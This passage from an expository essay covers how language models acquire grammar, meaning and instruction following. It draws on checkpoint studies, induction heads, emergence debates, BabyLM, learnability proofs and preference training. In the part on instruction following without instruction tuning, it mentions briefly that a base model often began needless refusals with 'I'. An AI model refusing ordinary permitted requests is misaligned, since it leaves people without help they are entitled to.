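Guessing would score 50% on both. Models with fewer than about 400 million parameters generally scored no better than that on meaning, and Pythia-160m scored lower, so the construction tended to shift its predictions in the wrong direction.

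Scivetti and colleagues then tested 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12b, spaced logarithmically from the start of training to the end. Accuracy on form peaked much earlier than accuracy on meaning. Scores on two broader tests, BLiMP and COMPS, also levelled off while accuracy on meaning was still no better than guessing. COMPS tests knowledge of the properties of different kinds of things. Scores on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, rose gradually, much like accuracy on meaning.

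The researchers also checked whether different abilities improved at the same time, by correlating the gains from one checkpoint to the next. Gains in meaning had almost no correlation with gains in form or on BLiMP, but had a correlation of 0.48 with gains in the part of EWoK about physical relations. A model plausibly needs some knowledge of size and weight to interpret a sentence about lifting rocks. But 19 checkpoints give only 18 gains, and the researchers looked at several domains of EWoK, so I would not rely heavily on the exact figure. The correlation also does not show that one kind of knowledge helped the model acquire the other.

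There is better evidence that Pythia-12b learned the "let alone" construction itself. It also learned to conclude from "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" that the tiny rock is harder to lift, even though this is implausible. Its progress on such sentences was much like its progress on plausible ones. Two smaller models from the Ettin family made early gains only where the conclusion agreed with common sense.

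Frequency may explain part of the delay. "Let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, and the model learned it more steadily than the other three. It is also the least ambiguous. All 100 occurrences sampled from a corpus of American English were real uses of the construction, compared with 31 of 100 for "never mind".

### Verb meanings before agreement

*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, by Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), reports the reverse order. They trained small GPT-2 models on 10 million tokens of speech to children, and others on adult conversation, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of British writing. They tested verb meaning with swapped verbs, as Zhu and colleagues had done. A model should prefer "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". They tested grammar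 with agreement pairs such as "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys" and "The painters in front of the waiter enjoys".

During the first pass through the text, accuracy on verbs rose steadily while accuracy on agreement stayed near chance. By the end of that pass, the models trained on speech to children scored almost 80% on verbs and under 60% on agreement. In the models trained on written text, accuracy on agreement caught up after about three passes. In the models trained on speech to children, the gap remained through all 20 passes, perhaps partly because the sentences averaged under five words, so the models had little practice with subjects far from their verbs.

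| | Paired-focus study | Child-directed study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-12b | Small GPT-2 models |
| Training text | About 300 billion tokens | 10 million tokens, read 20 times |
| Test of grammar | What the construction allows | Agreement of subject and verb |
| Test of meaning | An inference from the construction | Whether a verb fits its sentence |
| Learned first | Form | Verb meaning |

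The tests explain most of the disagreement. A model can choose "sit" over "try" without using any grammar, because "sit" often occurs near "stool". Padovani and colleagues also trained models on sentences with the words in random order, and these models still scored 79.9% on verbs, about the same as the ordinary models after one pass. The early lead in meaning may therefore be largely knowledge of which words occur together, which fits with the early rise of similarity in the larger models. Models also did well only on test sentences from the kind of text they had trained on, a limitation that someone who knew what "sit" means would not have.

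The studies also differ in the amount of text. The twenty passes through 10 million tokens in the study of child-directed speech total 200 million tokens, and Pythia-1b was still close to guessing on agreement after 128 million. The comparison is rough, because repeated text is not the same as new text, but the study of child-directed speech covers a stretch of learning that a large model goes through between its first few checkpoints. Together, the two studies support an order in which associations between words come first, then grammar, then inferences that need both grammar and knowledge of the world.

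A wider comparison supports the later part of this order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. Copying came first. Extracting a fact from a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to came fairly early, followed by simple logic and knowledge of the world, and then arithmetic with several steps. The order was similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and tasks made by combining two others mostly came after their parts. This regularity appeared when success meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but disappeared when it meant getting close to the model's own best score. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, too far to show the stages in which grammatical agreement develops.

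### How induction heads form

Copying comes early because a transformer can do it with a simple mechanism, the induction head. Suppose a story introduces the invented word "gallel", which the model processes as the tokens "gal" and "lel". When "gal" appears a second time, corpus statistics can't supply the next token, but two attention heads can together copy "lel" from the word's first appearance.

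1. At every position, a head in an early layer attends to the token before and adds its identity to the vector. The vector at the first "lel" now records that "gal" came before it.
2. At the second "gal", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches keys meaning "preceded by 'gal'". The key at the first "lel" matches, so nearly all the attention goes there.
3. The value at that position carries the identity of "lel", which raises the score of "lel" as the next token.

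The second of these, the induction head, works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that have never occurred together before. This lets a model use new names and words within a text, although copying "gallel" correctly doesn't require knowing what a gallel is.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 how these heads form. In the models they studied, the heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text, and the training loss showed a small bump. The timing alone doesn't prove that the heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the network to let each key include information about the preceding token, which makes the first head unnecessary. Single-layer models, which normally never show this improvement,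 then did, and deeper models showed it earlier.

Such a sudden change can happen without a sudden change in the text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers hid 95% of the examples during the critical period.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why an ability can appear abruptly. The study tested ten versions of each of five small Pythia models, each version starting from different random numbers. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The jump came at different times in different versions, and earlier on average in larger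 models. Some of the smallest models never made it. Imposing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint on the previous checkpoint recovered most of the gain, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

The same effect was clearer in an artificial task where each output depended on 3 of 16 input bits. The model's loss stayed flat for long stretches between sharp drops. When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention toward the relevant bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Until attention settles on the right positions, the rest of the network has little useful information to learn from.

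In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Angelica Chen and colleagues reported a similar pattern with grammar in BERT-style models, which fill in missing words. Some heads in these models abruptly begin to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss drops steeply at the same time, and accuracy on grammar tests rises soon after. When the researchers prevented these heads from developing, the models did not acquire the same grammatical abilities.

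### Does comprehension appear suddenly?

*Emergence* (2025) recounts that in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing up to a certain size, and far better than guessing above it. This made it seem that a model might begin to understand something without warning.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method can create such jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*<sup>10</sup>.

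| Probability of each token | Loss per token (bits) | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

A model whose probability of predicting each correct token rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has removed two thirds of its loss, but it still fails nearly every time on a long answer in which every token must be right. Minimal pairs have a related weakness, because a slight rise in the probability of "are" can move it above "is" and turn a wrong answer into a right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump with a continuous score, separating easy items from hard ones, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

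Some jumps pass such checks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on certain tasks stays at chance until the pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that this turning point remains when the scores are continuous. Jian and Manning's divergence measure is also continuous, and they still found a distinct starting point for each construction. The formation of induction heads is visible in the attention patterns as well as in the scores.

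Other sudden jumps in ability are due to chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), found that models of the same size can split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails, depending only on the random numbers used in training. Suppose two in ten small models learn a rule and eight in ten large ones do. Someone who trains one model of each size will probably see the small one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a sudden new ability, although the odds of success may have risen smoothly in between. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in tests of grammatical generalization and with continuous measures of loss.

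Whether a change looks sudden also depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. Most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 2 billion tokens apart, far more than a person hears or reads in a lifetime. The rise in agreement from 128 million to 4 billion tokens looks steep on a logarithmic axis, but by the end of it the model had been trained on about thirty times as much text as at the start.

The evidence suggests that some mechanisms appear suddenly, chiefly those that depend on a new pattern of attention, but not that a model begins to understand English at a particular moment. Pythia-1b handled agreement after 1.4% of its training, whereas Pythia-12b still scored no better than guessing on the meaning of "let alone" well after its grammar scores had levelled off, and its knowledge of the world grew gradually.

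## How much text is needed and what the learner brings to it

Pythia-1b reliably made verbs agree with their subjects only after training on about 4 billion tokens, or some 3 billion words. Children learn to do this from a small fraction of that number of words. Either the extra text mostly teaches other things, or children start with something that the model lacks.

### Children's input and models' corpora

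Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). That adds up to between 26 and 91 million words by age 13, so the usual figure of 100 million is slightly above the top of the range. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compares the 100 million words with the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 and describes the gap as three to four orders of magnitude, but it is closer to five. In the corpora used in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026), 10 million words came to about 13 million tokens. At that rate, Llama 3 trained on about 115,000 words for each of the child's 100 million.

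Newer models often train on more text. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, put the usual amount for pretraining at tens of trillions of tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, released in 2025, though that text covers 119 languages and includes a lot of computer code.

A modern corpus also has to supply facts about chemistry, law and football, so these ratios don't measure how much text is needed to learn English alone. A learner who gained an eighth of a bit per word could collect the estimated 12.5 million bits of English from 100 million words.

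### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 a group of researchers has run the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train the best model on about as much language as a child encounters. One track allows 10 million words and another 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the organizers' 100-million-word corpus, which includes 29 million words from CHILDES, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Entrants may use other text instead. Since 2025 they may train on at most ten times the word limit, counting repetitions.

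*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first winners did better than Llama 2 on the challenge's tests, although Llama 2 was trained on far more text. In 2025 the prize for language tasks in the smaller track went to AMLM Hard Decay, a model trained to fill in missing words, mostly those it still predicts badly. Simple Diffusion won the prize in the larger track. For comparison, the organizers retrained GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, and its best version averaged 63.0 on these tasks, while Simple Diffusion averaged 58.4.

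Gülbahar and colleagues later compared some of these models with their own design, RecursiveGPT, which passes each vector through the same layer many times. The last column of the table gives scores on a test in which a model reads a description of objects going in and out of a box, then chooses the box's correct contents from five options.

| Model | Words | Grammar (BLiMP) | World knowledge (EWoK) | Contents of boxes |
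|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| AMLM Hard Decay (2025) | 10 million | 71.4% | 51.0% | 44.2% |
| RecursiveGPT (2026) | 10 million | 72.2% | 52.0% | 24.5% |
| GPT-BERT (2025 version) | 100 million | 79.3% | 52.3% | 30.9% |
| RecursiveGPT-Large (2026) | 100 million | 80.7% | 55.0% | 32.7% |

A model can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters, but these models show almost no knowledge of the world on EWoK. The EWoK scores are erratic. GPT-BERT did better when trained on 10 million words than on 100 million, so Gülbahar and colleagues treat the results with caution. Even so, none of these models comes close to understanding simple stories as reliably as the larger Pythia models do.

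A larger network only partly makes up for having little text. Gülbahar and colleagues found that, with little text, enlarging an ordinary transformer eventually made it worse on new sentences, even as its training loss kept falling, because it was fitting the particular sentences in its corpus. Adding pictures hasn't helped much either. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, note that no BabyLM entry trained on both images and text has beaten the organizers' own models, and that no entry taught by a larger model has beaten the best text-only entries.

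### BabyLMs as evidence about children

Some psycholinguists and philosophers have concluded from language models that children can learn grammar without inborn knowledge of it. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) argue that the BabyLM results don't support this conclusion.

Part of their criticism is that the models fall short of human performance, which they put at roughly 90% on BLiMP. They cite studies suggesting that children have adult-like grammar by age five, after about 50 million words. The best model in their review, the original GPT-BERT of 2024, scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million. It scored higher than the 2025 version, possibly because the earlier rules set no limit on repetition.

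They also doubt that the training resembles childhood. Researchers haven't agreed on what a realistic corpus contains. Transcribed speech made up only about 19% of the text behind the 2024 winner, and AMLM Hard Decay trained on no speech to children. These models usually go through their text several times, while a child hears each sentence once. The best models also fill in gaps using the words on both sides, which a listener can't do.

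Training models on other text instead of speech to children makes little consistent difference to their scores. GPT-2 models did equally well on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. This inference is weaker than the rest of their case because, as they acknowledge, Wikipedia may contain as much information about grammar as CHILDES does, and Tsimane children in Bolivia learn their language although adults rarely address them directly.

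### Learning from correct sentences alone

In theory, even unlimited text might not be enough. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in certain classes from correct examples alone.

Let *L*<sub>0</sub> be a language with one sentence, "The dog slept." *L*<sub>1</sub> also allows "The old dog slept", *L*<sub>2</sub> adds "The old old dog slept", and so on. *L*<sub>∞</sub> allows any number of "old"s. The learner hears one correct sentence after another, guesses a language after each one, and succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language.

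Suppose a method succeeds on every language that has a limit. A speaker can defeat it as follows.

1. The speaker repeats "The dog slept" until the learner guesses *L*<sub>0</sub>. It must do so eventually, since *L*<sub>0</sub> may be the right answer.
2. The speaker adds "The old dog slept" and alternates between the two sentences until the learner guesses *L*<sub>1</sub>.
3. The speaker adds a sentence with one more "old" and continues in the same way forever.

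Every sentence of *L*<sub>∞</sub> eventually appears, so this is a complete presentation of *L*<sub>∞</sub>, yet the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner could instead guess *L*<sub>∞</sub> after hearing three "old"s, but if the language were really *L*<sub>3</sub>, no correct sentence would ever show that the guess was wrong. Gold showed that the same problem arises for any class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. This includes the classes of grammar that linguists commonly use to describe nested phrases.

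The proof depends on a speaker who may present sentences in any order and with any frequency. Real speakers don't choose their sentences to mislead a learner, so the absence of a sentence is informative. Suppose that speakers of *L*<sub>∞</sub> use two or more "old"s in one sentence out of a hundred. The chance of hearing 500 random sentences from them without an "old old" is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or 0.66%. If *L*<sub>1</sub> and *L*<sub>∞</sub> seemed equally likely at first, and their speakers otherwise use sentences in the same proportions, *L*<sub>1</sub> is now about 150 times as likely as *L*<sub>∞</sub>.

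Cross-entropy loss lets a model learn from the absence of certain sentences. A model that reserves 1% of its probability for sentences that never occur adds 0.0145 bits to its loss on each sentence that does occur. Over many sentences, gradient descent moves that probability elsewhere, even though nobody has told the model that phrases like "old old" are wrong. James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can identify grammars with nested phrases from correct sentences if the sentences occur with fixed probabilities. A language model doesn't have to identify the grammar, since nearly correct probabilities give nearly the lowest possible loss. But these results don't guarantee that a realistic amount of text or computation is enough.

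### Producing sentences without identifying the language

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that generating correct sentences is easier than identifying a language, even with Gold's uncooperative speaker. Their learner only has to reach a point after which every sentence it produces is new and correct.

This applies to the example only if the languages are infinite, so that new sentences never run out. Suppose speakers may join any number of clauses with "and". A learner who has heard "The old dog slept" can then produce "The old dog slept and the old dog slept", then a sentence with three clauses, and so on. All of these are correct whether the language allows one "old", seven or any number, so the learner can keep producing correct new sentences without ever finding out which is true.

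Their general method works for any numbered list of infinite languages that includes the right one. The learner crosses out every language that lacks a sentence it has heard. Among the remaining languages, it looks for those that lie entirely inside every remaining language earlier on the list. After enough sentences, the right language *K* meets this condition, because the earlier languages that don't contain all of *K* have been crossed out. Any language further down the list that also meets the condition must lie inside *K*. If the learner takes the last such language among those it has examined, every sentence in that language is correct.

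But always producing longer chains of "and" is a poor way to speak. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, and Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju, later showed that much of Gold's difficulty returns if the learner must also cover the whole language. In 2025 Kleinberg and Fan Wei found a method that eventually produces only correct sentences and still covers a positive fraction of the language.

None of these proofs concerns meaning, so they don't show that a fluent program understands anything. But they do weaken the argument that learning from correct text is impossible in principle. The method can rule out a language only after it is given a sentence that isn't in that language, so without any sentences it can't choose between English and the other languages on the list.

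### The poverty of the stimulus

The American linguist Noam Chomsky made a related argument based on the limited number of sentences children hear. Those sentences are consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children arrive at much the same complex rules as the people around them. He concluded that children must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be, which he called universal grammar.

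This argument is strongest where a simple wrong rule fits almost everything a child hears. English speakers turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" A child could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, but the correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only for sentences such as "The dog that is barking is hungry", which the wrong rule would turn into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children rarely make this error. Sentences that distinguish the rules are uncommon in speech to children, and parents don't regularly explain the difference. A learner that preferred rules about word order would therefore probably choose the wrong one, and the absence of the questions it predicts would help correct the mistake only slowly.

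The modelling evidence on such cases mostly favours Chomsky's side so far. Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on 9.6 million words from CHILDES failed to follow the correct rule for forming questions. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a set of sentence pairs built around the examples in this debate, and barely beat guessing on the pairs involving questions. Increasing the training text to 50 million words didn't help with those pairs.

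Other results show that models can learn more from child-sized corpora than one might expect. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain found in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models from the 2024 challenge had learned a varied set of constructions, including some that look identical on the surface. Much larger models also use English questions fluently without having been given a universal grammar. This shows that general-purpose learning can succeed with enough text, but not that the amount a child receives is enough.

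The failures of small transformers don't prove that children have inborn grammar, either. A different general-purpose learner might do better, and children have information that the models lack, such as what the speaker is looking at. Bazin and colleagues also conclude that current models neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument.

### Impossible languages

Every learner, even a transformer with random parameters, learns some patterns more easily than others. Chomsky has objected that we can learn nothing about human language from language models because they could learn languages impossible for people just as easily as possible ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim by training small GPT-2 models on the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus and on systematically altered versions of it.

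Some versions had shuffled or reversed sentences. Others followed a rule that depends on counting. In one, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural appeared four words after the verb, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became something like "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". No known human language has such a rule. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Shuffling impaired learning more than reversal or the counting rule did.

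Random shuffling destroys information, so any learner would predict shuffled text less well. But Kallini and colleagues also used fixed rearrangements, which a learner could in principle undo, and these were hard for the models too. The counting rule bears more directly on the dispute among linguists. In 2025 Tim Hunter objected that the comparison language put the marker right next to the verb, so the models may have done better on it because the distance was short, not because its rule was of a human kind.

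Attempts to extend the result to other languages have had mixed success. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) used 12 languages from four families and found that GPT-2 mostly learned each real language more easily than its impossible versions, but learned some impossible versions more easily than other real languages. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025) tried a wider set of alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and impossible versions about equally easily.

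A transformer trained on next-token prediction probably favours some properties of human languages, especially the tendency to put related words close together. This preference is too weak to distinguish human languages from other possible ones, and because it applies equally to French, it can't explain how a model learns English in particular.

### Training on brackets and proofs before English

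Developers can strengthen such general preferences through pre-pretraining, a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. The data can be sequences of brackets. To continue "( [ ( ]" correctly, a model must keep track of which brackets are still open, much as a reader must remember the subject "keys" until reaching its verb.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used formal proofs instead. A program generated derivations from 247 rules of logic, with each line following from earlier ones. For example, "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F" together give "Q or P". They trained a small model, with 254 million parameters, to predict the next line on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data, then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages.

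By the end, it averaged 87.4% on 17 simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the same network without pre-pretraining and 80.3% for one that started with brackets. It reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than the ordinary network. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model had reached 80%, which excluded any task that only the ordinary network learned. On BLiMP, all the models soon levelled off at about 80% and stayed close together.

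A month later Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether such gains last in larger models. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, in most cases after 500 steps on brackets. At 3 billion parameters, the bracket training raised the average score on ten general tests by 1.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text. The benefit lasted through 100 billion tokens of pretraining. On one mixture of text, the bracket training saved at least 21 billion tokens and took about 1% of the computation. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less, an average of about 0.6 points. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and one of the four text mixtures showed little benefit.

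Training on brackets first produced a stable gain on BLiMP, a test of grammar, in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text. This is evidence against earlier researchers' assumption that brackets teach a network something like grammar. All 12 combinations did improve at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text. Yamaguchi and colleagues also compared different kinds of artificial data in models with 3 billion parameters.

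| Artificial data | General tests (points) | BLiMP (points) | Loss when repeating a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers for each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| A grid of cells that changes by a fixed rule | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The grid helped about as much as brackets did, even though it has no nested structure. To predict a cell, the model has to find the corresponding cells in the grid's previous state, just as it has to find the opening bracket that a closing one matches. Removing duplicates, by contrast, only requires a record of which symbols have already appeared. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore think useful artificial data teaches a network to look up a particular earlier position. Induction heads do something similar, and a model can use this ability in any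 language.

A network trained only on brackets or proofs has learned no English. Cheng and colleagues replaced the network's vectors for logical symbols with random ones for 32,000 English tokens. Without any information about which token is which, a model can do no better on average than to give them all the same probability, for a loss of about 15 bits. By the end of the English text, the loss was about 3.5 bits. Training on proofs first made early learning faster but changed the final loss by only 0.014 bits. Children may bring much more to the task through evolved capacities for learning, but they too start without any English words.

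## From predicting text to carrying out requests

A base model has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. It may continue "List three rivers in France" with "List three mountains in Spain". This is a reasonable prediction if the text is a worksheet, and it doesn't show that the model misread the request. If the prompt is "Question: List three rivers in France. Answer:", an answer becomes the likely continuation, and a capable base model will probably name the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône.

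### Learning a task from the prompt

A prompt can also set a task through examples. After "dog: chien, house: maison, book:", a model can continue with "livre", although nobody has mentioned translation. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the prompt while its parameters stay the same. Induction heads can copy the pattern of word, colon and word, but they can't copy "livre" because it isn't in the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed in-context learning on a large scale in 2020. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), base models like GPT-3 could solve new tasks from a few examples but could not follow arbitrary instructions.

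Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model in effect infers what kind of document it is continuing. If *c* stands for a kind of document, the prediction is

*p*(next | prompt) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(next | *c*, prompt) *p*(*c* | prompt).

Suppose that 80% of texts that start with a question are worksheets and the other 20% are pages of questions with answers. An answer follows a question 90% of the time on the answer pages and 2% of the time on the worksheets, so the probability of an answer after the first question is only 20%. If the prompt shows one answered question, the odds that the text is an answer page rise 45-fold, from 0.25 to 11.25, and the probability that the next question gets an answer rises to 83%. After two answered questions, it is 90%.

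Pretraining encourages this kind of inference because the beginning of a document helps predict the rest. Xie and colleagues tested the idea on artificial text in which each document had a hidden concept. Transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, both learned in context, so the ability doesn't require attention. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later proof that the error is at most log(*N*)/τ, where *N* is the number of sources the text might come from and τ is the length of the context. Identifying one of 1,000 sources takes about 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per token over 100 tokens.

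Real models only approximate this calculation. The order of independent examples should not change its result, but it does change the answers of large models, and Xie and colleagues saw the same effect in their small models. Among the models they trained, larger ones also learned better in context than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which is another reason not to judge an ability by the average loss.

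### Training on instructions and preferences

Instruction tuning makes answering requests the default. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, and continue to train the base model with the loss

*L* = −(1/*k*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*(response<sub>*i*</sub> | instruction<sub>*i*</sub>).

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but only the tokens of the response count. Markers show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin, and the model learns to stop by predicting a final token. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of data. Models such as FLAN and T0 learned from collections of clearly defined tasks, which were meant to prepare them for new tasks. InstructGPT and Alpaca learned from varied requests like those of ordinary users.

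A second method uses people's preferences between responses. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it for InstructGPT. People compared responses to the same request *x*, and the researchers trained a reward model, which gives each response *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If people preferred *y*<sub>+</sub> to *y*<sub>−</sub>, the loss for that pair is

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>+</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>−</sub>)).

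A difference of 2 between the scores means a predicted probability of 88% that a person will prefer the first response. The language model then writes responses, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to raise their scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier probabilities *p*<sub>0</sub>. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

*p*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup>.

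Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization in 2023. It rearranges this formula to express *r* in terms of *p* and *p*<sub>0</sub>, so developers can train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

People judge whole responses, so training on their preferences can penalize a fluent falsehood that next-token prediction would reward. This works only as well as people can spot falsehoods. For mathematics, developers often replace human judgement with a program that checks the final answer.

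### Do these stages add abilities or select them?

The formula for the ideal result multiplies the model's old probabilities, so it can only make existing responses more or less likely. The superficial alignment hypothesis is the broader claim that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and later learn mainly which style of response to use. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues supported it by showing that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. A year later, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues got base models to follow instructions with only a well-designed prompt and a few examples. They also found that a base model would have chosen 77.7% of the tokens in a good response.

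Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further and trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses without the requests that had prompted them. The training data therefore contained no direct information about which response goes with which request. They compared this model with a version of Llama-2-7B that had ordinary instruction tuning. A language model judged which of the two gave the better response, and a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

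| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on responses alone | 43.3% |
| Training on mathematical word problems | 23.7% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three handwritten rules, with no training | 24.4% |

The model trained on poems didn't answer everything in verse. The one trained on word problems gave ordinary answers to other questions, but often ended them with four hash signs and a number, as in its training data. Of the three rules, one gradually made stopping more likely, another penalized repeated tokens, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. One of these tokens was "I", which the base model often used to begin a needless refusal. None of the rules contains information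 about what a request means.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already match requests with responses. It gave a request's own response a higher probability than a response to another request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. The base model could therefore already match the two, but it usually gave some other kind of text a higher probability than either response. Because the pretraining text might have included instruction data, Hewitt and colleagues repeated the main tests on an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any, and the results were similar. The instruction-tuned model was still a fairly weak point of comparison, because it was small and tuned on only 1,030 examples.

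*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures how much information such an adaptation needs. It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and compares this length with and without access to a model. The exact minimum is uncomputable, so the study uses short programs that work, counting any training data, prompts or new parameters they contain. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes performed well on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a pretrained model typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but training after pretraining reduced this by several orders of magnitude. Critics such as Raghavendra and Lambert object that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the ability were already complete after pretraining.

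Reinforcement learning has sharpened this dispute. Researchers often compare models by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But much longer training raised a model's accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the scoring ignored answer format. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern for factual questions, where the trained models' advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which base models also caught up on mathematics when given many attempts.

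Other experiments suggest the opposite. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on an unfinished base model raised its success rate with both 1 and 32 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on a film quotation that a model initially produced about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%.

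I think the two groups of results conflict less than they seem to. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would eventually solve everything. But small gains on each step of a task, or each token of a long answer, multiply. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 70% of the time completes the whole task about once in 1,250 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 36% of attempts. Making each correct step more likely can therefore let a model do something it would almost never have done before.

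Most of these experiments involve mathematics, programming or searching for information. The results of Hewitt and colleagues are more direct evidence about understanding ordinary requests, and they suggest that most of this ability comes from pretraining.

### Implied meaning

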